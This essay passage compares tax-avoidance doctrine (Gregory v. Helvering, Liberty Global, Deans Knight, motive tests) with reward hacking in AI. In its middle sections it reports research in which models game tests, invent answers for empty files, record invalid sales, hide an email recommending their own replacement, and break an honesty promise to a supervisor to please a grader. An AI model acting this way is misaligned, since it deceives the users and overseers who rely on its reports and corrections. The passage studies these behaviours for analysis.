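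Stein suggests that the intention in Rabbi Joshua's advice was a part of the ritual act that the owner attached outwardly, and that it defined the act rather than the person. On this reading, the advice was not a recommendation to lie, although it looks like one. The Babylonian Talmud gives more weight to what people actually intended. Its version of the pit case requires the owner to slaughter one of the two animals, and its editors changed other early texts so that intentions and actions matched. In a review of the book, Fraade (2024) reports that Stein Hain finds intention a less reliable criterion in the Babylonian Talmud.

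In Stein's account, the rabbis of the Palestinian Talmud allowed cunning that protected people from a loss they had not caused, but rejected cunning for profit or mere convenience, even when it had the right form. The actor's purpose mattered because the rabbis compared it with the values of the law. A declaration could not make a scheme for profit count as protection from loss.

### The case against motive tests

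The main objection is that the same act becomes lawful or unlawful depending on why someone did it. Suppose a country applied a main-purpose test to the asset example. The gift saves the family 30 in tax and costs k in fees and trouble. Apart from any tax saving, the holder values helping the relative at b. All four holders below make the gift, because b + 30 is greater than k.

| Holder | b | k | Would give without the tax saving? | Would give for the tax saving alone? |
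|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly saving tax | 5 | 20 | No | Yes |
| Either reason is enough | 40 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Mainly helping the relative | 40 | 35 | Yes | No |
| Needs both reasons | 10 | 35 | No | No |

In every row the treasury receives 10 instead of 40. So if the rule is meant to tax whoever controlled the asset when the choice was made, the gifts defeat its purpose equally. A legislature that cares only about the lost 30 has no reason to distinguish between the four holders.

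The table also shows how hard it is to define "one of the main purposes". South Centre's *Combatting Tax Treaty Abuse* (2021) lists conditions under which tax authorities may be reluctant to use the principal purpose test. One is that the taxpayer would have done the transaction in exactly the same way without the tax advantage. The second and third holders meet this condition. But saving tax would have been enough to motivate the second holder, so an official could reasonably call it one of the main purposes. The paper leaves room for that conclusion because a taxpayer must meet this condition together with several others.

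Motives are also easy to disguise. The holder who mainly wants to save tax can write to the relative about the importance of family and keep a copy on file. Katz has argued that people cannot fool themselves so easily. As Stein recounts, Jesuits advised a criminal's servant to think about his wages instead of his master's crimes, and Katz replied that someone who sets out to kill "accidentally" has killed intentionally. That is a good answer to the servant, but it gives little help to a court that has only the letter as evidence of the holder's motive.

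Courts can reduce the problem by inferring motives from facts that are hard to fake, such as the higher tax that Nordcurrent's group paid in Britain. But the more they rely on such facts, the less the inquiry differs from an objective test of substance. Buell's test has a further weakness, since a client with a confident lawyer may not be conscious of any wrongdoing, while a more scrupulous person who does the same thing may be. These objections are strongest when motive alone decides the case. Under Article 6 it does not, because a taxpayer with a bad motive still wins if the law was meant to give the advantage.

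### Exploiting a reward and gaming a task

Machine-learning researchers use "reward hacking" for two processes, and the actor's motive plays a different role in each. In the first, a faulty training reward reinforces behaviour that the designers did not want. A chatbot whose reward slightly favours flattery will become more flattering, whether or not it knows that a reward exists. In the second, a model reads a task and the test for it, which stands in for what the user wants, and finds a way to pass the test without doing the task. The model may be long past training and receiving no reward.

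One process can lead to the other, since a model that earned rewards by cheating on tests may cheat on new ones. But either can occur without the other. A faulty reward can teach a model to flatter even when there is no task to game, and good training might teach a persistence that turns into cheating when a task is impossible. Similarly, one company may copy a successful rival's structure and prosper because the structure saves tax, without knowing that it does. Another may have lawyers search the statute for the same structure, and a main-purpose test targets this second company.

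Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, studied how finished models behave when they can game a task. They built eight settings, three of them coding tasks (data entry and the two programming settings). Their definition of specification gaming has no condition about motive. An action counts if it scores highly on an evaluation function and developers or users did not intend it.

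| Setting | Situation | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | The model must give each customer a link for rating its work | Withholding the link more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | One of several task files is empty | Inventing an answer for it |
| Email assistant | A colleague recommends a replacement for the user's assistant | Hiding the email more often when it concerns the email assistant than when it concerns a Slack assistant |
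| Sales | Valid sales fall short of the quota | Recording an invalid sale to reach it |
| Programming, easy | One of the tests expects a wrong output | Passing every test, including the wrong one |
| Programming, hard | The same, with a harder problem | The same |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | The model learns that a wrong answer will score best | Choosing that answer |
| Multiple choice, reward | A misaligned action earns a high reward and an aligned one does not | Choosing the misaligned action |

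The customer-service and email settings come close to testing for motive because they compare two conditions. If a model withholds the link from 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate is 20%. If it withholds the link from 30% of both, the rate is 0, since forgetfulness would explain the omissions. The comparison still isn't proof, because asking a furious customer for a rating can make matters worse, and a model might skip the link out of tact.

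Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all the leading models they tested, most of them from 2025, gamed at least some of the time in a majority of the settings. To find out what reinforcement learning contributes, they compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first to reason. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

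Telling the models not to use a particular exploit cut the rate to nearly zero in the sales setting but had less effect on the programming tasks. A model that stops when told may have misunderstood what its user wanted, or it may have understood and used the exploit anyway. Buell would distinguish these cases, but the researchers' definition counts both as gaming.

### Measuring whether a model acts for its grader

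Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to measure the reason for a model's behaviour directly. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its output. Trying to please the grader and trying to help the user lead to identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, so the researchers had to separate the two motives.

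They did this by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the measure is

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

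A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference when preferences conflict. Changing only the grader's preference had not worked, because models inferred that other people wanted the same thing. As a check, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

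They then applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents reversed those preferences. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while the model's choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. That makes it less likely that the later versions were simply more open to suggestion.

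This is better evidence of motive than a court can usually get. South Centre's comparison requires an official to imagine what a taxpayer would have done without the tax advantage, whereas the researchers could run both copies. But a model's choices can also misrepresent its motives. Højmark and colleagues found one model that chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice, and others that recognized the conflict as a test. To try to reduce this problem, the researchers instilled the beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt. The measure also does not show whether a model values its grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Main-purpose tests have the same limit, since they do not depend on what the taxpayer wants the money for.

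### Which uses of "loophole" need a motive

"The tax code has a loophole" describes the law, so it can be true whatever anyone's motive, and even before anyone has used the loophole. Liu and colleagues could therefore count their program's plans as loopholes without asking why it wrote them. "The family exploited a loophole" describes what people did, and it usually implies that they knew about the tax saving and acted at least partly to get it. A father who had never heard of the lower rate would have benefited from the loophole by accident. Blaming him would require something beyond this knowledge and motive, such as Buell's consciousness of wrongdoing.

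The published definitions of hackability fit the first use. Two agents that follow the same policy in the same environment have the same visit counts, so every reward function gives them the same value. No condition on those values can distinguish a tax-saver from a generous relative, whether it compares pairs of policies or a policy with a baseline. The family's payoff doesn't measure motive either, because it records only what the gift brings in.

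A motive condition therefore has to say what the agent would do if the proxy were different. Let A(P) be the policy an agent follows when it believes that the proxy is P, and let P′ be a version of P that no longer favours the suspect behaviour. The pairwise definition then becomes

J_P(A(P)) > J_P(A(P′)) and J_R(A(P)) < J_R(A(P′))

where R is the true reward. For the holder, P′ could be a law that taxes the gift at 40. Take the two holders in the table whose costs are 20. For both, giving leaves the family with 70 instead of 60 and the treasury with 10 instead of 40, so the original definition counts both gifts. Under P′, the holder who is mainly saving tax keeps the asset, and the inequalities hold. The holder with two sufficient reasons gives it away anyway, so the two policies are the same and the gift no longer counts. The baseline definition could take a similar addition, by requiring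 that the agent fall below the baseline under P but not under P′.

The added condition is useful for task gaming, where the same trained model can behave differently depending on what it believes about its test. It is of little use for faulty training rewards, because A(P) would then have to mean the policy that results from training on P, and an agent trained on a different reward will usually behave differently. The racing boat that circles for bonus items would meet the condition, although nothing suggests that it has any beliefs about its reward.

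Whether to add the condition depends on what the definition is for. A designer repairing a reward, like a legislature closing a loophole, needs to know about every harmful reversal, including those that nobody sought. Someone predicting how a model will behave under a new grader needs to know what goal it pursues, even if it has done no harm yet. A reward-seeking model does just what its designers want while its grader is accurate, but Højmark and colleagues warn that its behaviour may change when the grader is flawed or absent. A definition that requires a loss of true reward cannot identify such a model before that loss occurs.

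## What recharacterization after the fact does to the definition

The asset example has so far assumed that a gift stays a gift for tax purposes. But courts and tax authorities can later recharacterize it as a different transaction and tax it accordingly. The holder may not learn until years after the gift whether the family owes 10 or 40. Any definition that classifies acts by their legal results therefore has to specify whether it means the results the holder expected or those a court later imposed.

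### Gregory v. Helvering

The leading American case began in 1928 (LexPlug, *Gregory v. Helvering*). Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares in United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had handed her the shares as a dividend, she would have owed income tax on their full value. Instead, she used a provision that let companies reorganize without an immediate tax on their shareholders.

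| September 1928 | Step | Result under the words of the statute |
|---|---|---|
| 18th | Gregory's side sets up a new company, Averill | No tax |
| 21st | United transfers the Monitor shares to Averill, which issues all its own shares to Gregory | No tax, because the transfer meets the definition of a reorganization |
| 24th | Averill dissolves and distributes the Monitor shares to Gregory | Tax on her gain only, at the lower rate for capital gains |
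| Immediately afterwards | Gregory sells the Monitor shares | No further gain to tax |

Averill did no other business, and nobody had intended it to. Gregory sold the shares for about $133,000 and reported a capital gain of about $76,000. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue disregarded the reorganization and taxed her as if United had paid her the full $133,000 as a dividend.

The Board of Tax Appeals sided with Gregory, reasoning that the more detailed a statute is, the less room judges have to interpret it. Judge Learned Hand reversed that decision in the Second Circuit's *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), though he conceded most of her case. He wrote that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes as low as possible, and that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". He accepted that the facts fitted the dictionary definition of every term in the statute. Nor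 would it have mattered that the plan was an elaborate scheme to escape tax, if Congress had meant to exempt such a plan. But he argued that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, as a melody is more than its notes. Hand thought that Congress had exempted reorganizations so that people could rearrange a business they were running, and Averill had nothing to do with running one.

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the lower court's decision. The justices agreed that taxpayers have a right to reduce or avoid tax by lawful means, and they did not hold Gregory's motive against her. She lost because her plan, although it matched the statute's terms, was not the kind of reorganization the statute was meant for. Someone with the same motive and a real business to divide could have won.

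Lawyers still disagree about what the Court did. Some think it interpreted the word "reorganization" and found that Averill had never qualified, much as the English judges found that the chicken coop had always been a vehicle. On that reading, Gregory received a taxable dividend in 1928, but nobody could be sure of it. Others think the Court overrode a result that the words did produce, so that her transaction became a dividend more than six years after she had sold the shares.

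### The American economic substance test

*Gregory* became the origin of the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into section 7701(o) of the tax code with the *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010*. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if two things are true:

- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, and
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it.

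Effects on federal income tax count towards neither half. The first half resembles the equivalence account because it compares what the taxpayer had before and after. The second, like the main-purpose tests, concerns the actor's purpose. A taxpayer who fails either half loses the tax benefit.

The taxpayer also owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they did not adequately disclose the transaction. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) explains that liability is strict, so a taxpayer generally cannot avoid the penalty by showing good faith or reasonable cause.

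The gift in the asset example would probably pass the first half, because the holder's income falls from 100 to 0 and the transfer is permanent, even though the family is no worse off. The second half depends on whether the holder had a substantial reason besides tax, such as the relative's need for money. An American holder could also cite *Blair*, in which the recipient of income-producing property owed the tax on its income. The risk of recharacterization is therefore probably low for a plain gift in the United States.

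### Where Liberty Global stands

The main current dispute about section 7701(o) is over the word "relevant". Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company with a British parent, planned to sell its interest in a Belgian subsidiary to that parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. A 2017 law had introduced a deduction for certain foreign dividends and a tax on certain foreign earnings. The tax applied only if the foreign company had an actual American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. Liberty Global and its advisers noticed that earnings created shortly before a sale could escape the tax and still support the deduction.

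In December 2018, the company carried out the sixteenth and final version of the plan, "Project Soy", in four steps over four days. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper for the subsidiary, and the fourth was the sale. Because of those earnings, the company could report its gain as a dividend and deduct all of it. It sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps failed both halves of the test, but argued that the doctrine was not relevant to a plan that followed the code's words and used ordinary steps, such as forming companies and choosing how to classify them. In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), two of the three Tenth Circuit judges rejected this argument. They held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. They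 considered the four steps together, because planners could otherwise protect any scheme by including a few ordinary transactions. The company therefore owed tax on the sale as though the first three steps had never happened.

Judge Eid dissented, arguing that the doctrine is relevant only when the tax provision at issue depends on economic reality or on the taxpayer's motive. Provisions that use terms like "loss" and "indebtedness" qualify, because someone can produce the paperwork for a loss without losing anything. Eid would not apply the doctrine to the check-the-box choice, which exists for administrative convenience and needs no business reason. Eid reads *Gregory* as a case about the meaning of "reorganization", and thinks the majority's test gives the government "a blank check".

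On 17 August 2026 the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case before all its judges, though three, including Eid, had voted to do so. The company could then only ask the Supreme Court to take the case. In a second dissent, Eid wrote that requiring a separate relevance inquiry would be consistent with *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), in which the Tax Court held that relevance is a separate question from the two-part test. The Patels lost even with relevance treated separately, because the Tax Court unanimously found no substance in their payments to supposed insurance companies, and it upheld the 40% penalty.

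### Canada's general anti-avoidance rule

Canada's rule, in section 245 of the *Income Tax Act*, refers explicitly to the purpose of the law. Suarez, Goldbach and Egberts (2023) explain that it lets the Canada Revenue Agency redetermine the tax consequences of a transaction. Before 2024, the rule applied when the taxpayer got a tax benefit, the transaction was not primarily for a genuine non-tax purpose, and the result abused the provisions the taxpayer relied on.

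The Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) shows how the third condition works. A struggling drug-research company had about $90 million of unused losses and tax credits but no profits to set them against. The Act lets a company carry losses forward for 20 years. If someone acquires control of the company, though, it generally can't use its earlier losses unless it continues the same or a similar business. "Control" usually means owning enough shares to elect a majority of the board.

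The company moved its assets and debts into a new parent. A venture capital firm, Matco, then paid $3 million for a debenture, a form of debt, which it could convert into 35% of the voting shares and all the non-voting ones. The parent kept shares carrying 65% of the votes, but Matco guaranteed it at least $800,000 for them. In the meantime, the parent and the company needed Matco's consent for almost anything important. Matco found a new business for the company. The company took the name Deans Knight, raised money from the public, invested it in high-yield debt and deducted the old losses from the profits.

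Both sides agreed that Matco had never acquired control in the sense of the Act, but the Court ruled against the company by seven to one. Justice Rowe distinguished the restriction's rationale from the means Parliament had used to carry it out. The restriction was meant to stop unrelated people from buying a company to use its losses for a different business. Share ownership was a clear and convenient measure, but it did not fully capture this aim. In the terms of this comparison, the judges treated legal control as the proxy and the company's continuity as what Parliament cared about.

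According to EY, Parliament also added section 256.1 to stop schemes like this one. That provision dates from 2013, after the tax years in dispute, so it could not have settled the case, but the general rule allowed the courts to reach back to 2009.

In 2024 Canada's Parliament strengthened the general anti-avoidance rule, which can now apply when saving tax is only one of a transaction's main purposes. Parliament also added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit, which taxpayers can avoid by disclosing the transaction, and gave the authorities three more years to reassess undisclosed transactions. A significant lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse, but is not conclusive. One sign of weak substance is that the combined chances of profit and loss for the taxpayer and closely connected people stay the same. A gift within a family that shares its money could therefore appear to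 have less substance under the Canadian rule than under the American one.

*Deans Knight* is also relevant to the gift to an adult child, which Canada's attribution rule does not mention. The majority held that even a precise and carefully drafted provision can be abused, so a court could look for a rationale that extends to adults. Justice Côté, dissenting, thought that when Parliament leaves a highly foreseeable gap in a specific anti-avoidance rule, the gap is probably intentional. That argument seems stronger for adult children than it was for Matco, because anyone who writes "under 18" into a rule about family gifts must have considered older children.

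### A map from each transaction to the one that bears the tax

We can describe these doctrines with one function. Let T(x) be the tax that the words of the law impose on transaction x. A recharacterization map m sends each transaction to the one whose tax the taxpayer must pay, so the bill is

T(m(x)), instead of T(x)

For most transactions, m(x) = x, meaning the transaction is not recharacterized. In *Gregory*, m maps the reorganization, liquidation and sale to a dividend. In *Liberty Global*, it maps steps 1 through 4 to step 4 alone. Lord Tomlin would have allowed m(x) to differ from x only when the documents hide a different transaction.

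Now suppose the holder in the asset example does not know what a court will do. With probability q, the family pays tax as if the holder had kept the asset. The expected payoff from giving is

(1 − q) × 90 + q × 60 = 90 − 30q

If a court rules against the family with probability q, the expected payoff from trying is 90 − 30q, which is never below 60, the payoff from keeping. Without a penalty or other cost, the family loses nothing by trying, even if a court is certain to rule against it. With an adviser's fee of 10, the expected payoff is 80 − 30q, which falls below 60 when q exceeds two-thirds.

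A penalty has a similar effect but applies only when the attempt fails. The unpaid tax is 30, so a 20% penalty costs 6 and makes the expected payoff 90 − 36q. The table ignores fees and assumes the family cares only about the average result.

| Penalty on the unpaid 30 | Expected payoff from giving | Giving is worse than keeping when |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 − 30q | Never |
| 20%, as in the US with disclosure | 90 − 36q | q > 0.83 |
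| 25%, as in Canada without disclosure | 90 − 37.5q | q > 0.80 |
| 40%, as in the US without disclosure | 90 − 42q | q > 0.71 |

These thresholds are high because q includes the chance that anyone examines the gift. If the authority examines one gift in four and wins every time, then q = 0.25, and the 20% penalty leaves an expected payoff of 81. Keeping would be the better choice only if the penalty exceeded 90, three times the unpaid tax.

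The higher penalty for silence may not persuade the family to disclose, either. Suppose the authority examines every disclosed gift and one in four undisclosed gifts, and wins 80% of the cases it brings. Disclosure then gives q = 0.8 and an expected payoff of 61.2, while silence gives q = 0.2 and an expected payoff of 81.6, even with the doubled penalty. Large companies that the authorities audit regularly have less to gain from silence.

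### Hackability when the proxy includes the court

Skalse and colleagues' definition compares two fixed reward functions. The simplest way to apply it here is to make the map part of the proxy. The value of a policy is already an average over chance events, so a known q causes no difficulty. With a 20% penalty, the two lawful acts have these expected scores:

| Act | Family's payoff | Purpose score |
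|---|---|---|
| Keep | 60 | 40 |
| Give | 90 − 36q | 10 + 30q |

The purpose score is again the tax collected, excluding penalties. Keeping has the higher purpose score whenever q is below 1, and giving has the higher payoff when q is below 0.83. The rankings are therefore opposite, and the pair is hackable, exactly when the gift is worth attempting. Above 0.83 the rankings agree. Without the penalty, they would remain opposite for every q below 1, so the hack would disappear only if courts were certain to recharacterize the gift.

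*Gregory* shows that the enlarged proxy also has to cover whole histories. The transfer on 21 September looked the same as the first step of a genuine reorganization. It looked like a dividend largely because Averill was dissolved three days later. If Averill had gone on to run a business, the same transfer could have kept its tax-free treatment. The reward for a step therefore cannot depend only on what has happened up to that step. A designer could handle this by recording the history in the state and giving the whole reward at the end.

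A more serious difficulty is that courts use the law's purpose to decide what m does. If judges identified the purpose perfectly and corrected every departure from it, the enlarged proxy would agree with the true reward because it would contain the true reward. Finding the pair unhackable would then not show how well the statute was drafted. The test is informative only because judges make mistakes and authorities miss cases, which is why q matters so much.

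The map also works differently on people and on trained agents. Taxpayers can read *Gregory* and change their plans before anyone audits them. An agent that learns by trial and error responds only to the scores it receives during training. If a designer rescores its runs during training, the agent learns from the enlarged proxy, but rescoring them afterward doesn't change the policy until someone retrains it. Liu and colleagues' program is closer to a legislature than to a court, since each patch blocks later plans but leaves in place the reward for the plan that prompted it.

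### Hackability when the status is unsettled

The other approach is to deny that the act has any settled status before judgment. Whether this is right depends on how we read *Gregory*. If courts discover what the law already required, there is one correct map from the start, and q measures only the taxpayer's ignorance of it. The pair is then either hackable or unhackable in 1928, even if nobody finds out which until 1935. If courts create the result, the proxy is incomplete in 1928, and whether the pair is hackable is not yet determined.

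Using expected values avoids choosing between these theories, but the verdict can differ from one based on the final result. Suppose q is 0.5. Before judgment, giving has an expected payoff of 72 and an expected purpose score of 25, so it is a hack compared with keeping. If a court then recharacterizes the gift, the family ends up with 54 and the treasury collects the full 40 in tax, plus the penalty. Of the two definitions, only the one based on expected values counts this failed attempt as a hack.

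Expected values are more useful for predicting what people will do, because people must choose before the judgment. But calculating them requires an estimate of q, and two careful lawyers may disagree about q when no court has considered a similar plan. Hackability then depends on whose estimate we use, which it did not under the original definition.

### Effects on the other definitions

Under the mismatch account, a loophole is an act in C ∖ F, meaning that it defeats the law's purpose but the law does not forbid it. Recharacterization takes the gift out of C without putting it in F. The relative still owns the asset and the gift is still lawful, but the treasury collects 40, so the gift no longer defeats the law's purpose. The theory of atypical wrongs produces the same tax bill by treating the gift as forbidden. A strict-liability penalty makes the two approaches harder to tell apart,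 since the holder then pays extra for making a lawful gift.

Under the equivalence account, a loophole now exists when x ~ y but T(m(x)) ≠ T(m(y)). If m sends all equivalent transactions to a single transaction, no loopholes remain, but the account does not specify which transaction that should be. In *Gregory*, *Deans Knight* and *Liberty Global*, the judges chose the version with the higher tax because they thought the legislature had intended it. A rule based on equivalence alone could just as well have given every shareholder who received a dividend the lower tax that Gregory claimed.

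Recharacterization also reduces the manipulation that Katz and Sandroni call resequencing, because a roundabout route no longer saves tax if the court taxes it like the direct one. People can still plan around the conditions that trigger recharacterization. For example, Gregory might have won if Averill had run a small business for a few years before dissolving. The result still depends on the route, which fits the Anti-Evasion Proposition.

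The baseline definition produces an odd result. When 80% of holders kept the asset, 10% gave it away and 10% hid the income, the family's payoff did not count as a proxy, so the gift was not reward hacking. Now let q be 0.5 with a 20% penalty, and use the expected scores for each act. The covariance becomes

0.08 × (−180) + 0.08 × 800 + 0.01 × 800 = 57.6

which is positive, so the payoff counts as a proxy again. Giving still has the highest payoff, 72, and its purpose score of 25 is below the population average of 34.5. The gift is now reward hacking. The courts have made it less harmful to the law's purpose, and this has brought it within the definition.

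### The objection from fair notice

The Westminster view's argument from fair notice is also the main objection to recharacterization. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine*, a text on an earlier bill, notes that taxpayers may generally rely on the code's detailed rules when they plan, yet courts may deny them a tax benefit even if they meet the literal requirements. According to Crowell's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*, groups supporting the company argued that taxpayers acting in good faith cannot foresee recharacterization but still face strict-liability penalties. Côté similarly warned that the majority's approach in *Deans Knight* invited unbounded judicial discretion.

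Defenders reply that people can foresee how courts will apply a standard, even when they cannot deduce the answer from a text. Liberty Global can hardly claim that a challenge came as a surprise. *Gregory* had been decided 83 years before the company carried out its plan. The company had described the opportunity in its own documents as a "mismatch", and its executives knew that the Treasury might close it retroactively. The Treasury issued such a regulation in 2019, though the trial court later held it invalid because the department had skipped the required public consultation.

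The Supreme Court of Canada answers more broadly that a general rule always brings some uncertainty, but that the structure of the test keeps it within reasonable limits. In particular, a court may deny the benefit only if the abuse is clear. Taxpayers who want certainty can also choose the ordinary route. In the asset example, the holder can always keep the asset and owe exactly 40.

The reply works well for Liberty Global, but it is weaker where judges disagreed. Gregory won before the Board of Tax Appeals, and Deans Knight won in the Tax Court. If experienced tax judges can conclude from the completed facts that a plan works, a taxpayer could reasonably have thought so beforehand. Such a taxpayer had notice of a risk but not of the result. That notice may justify collecting the tax that the direct route would have cost, but it is a weaker justification for a penalty that ignores good faith.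 On this point, Canada's exemption for disclosed transactions is easier to defend than the American rule, which charges 20% even when the transaction is disclosed.

Uncertainty can also deter people from plans the legislature would have accepted. A holder who wants to help a relative but expects q to be 0.9 has an expected payoff of 57.6 from giving, compared with 60 from keeping, and may abandon the gift. Preng and colleagues already suggest that taxpayers who rely on ordinary choices, such as funding a business with debt instead of shares, document their non-tax reasons where practical.
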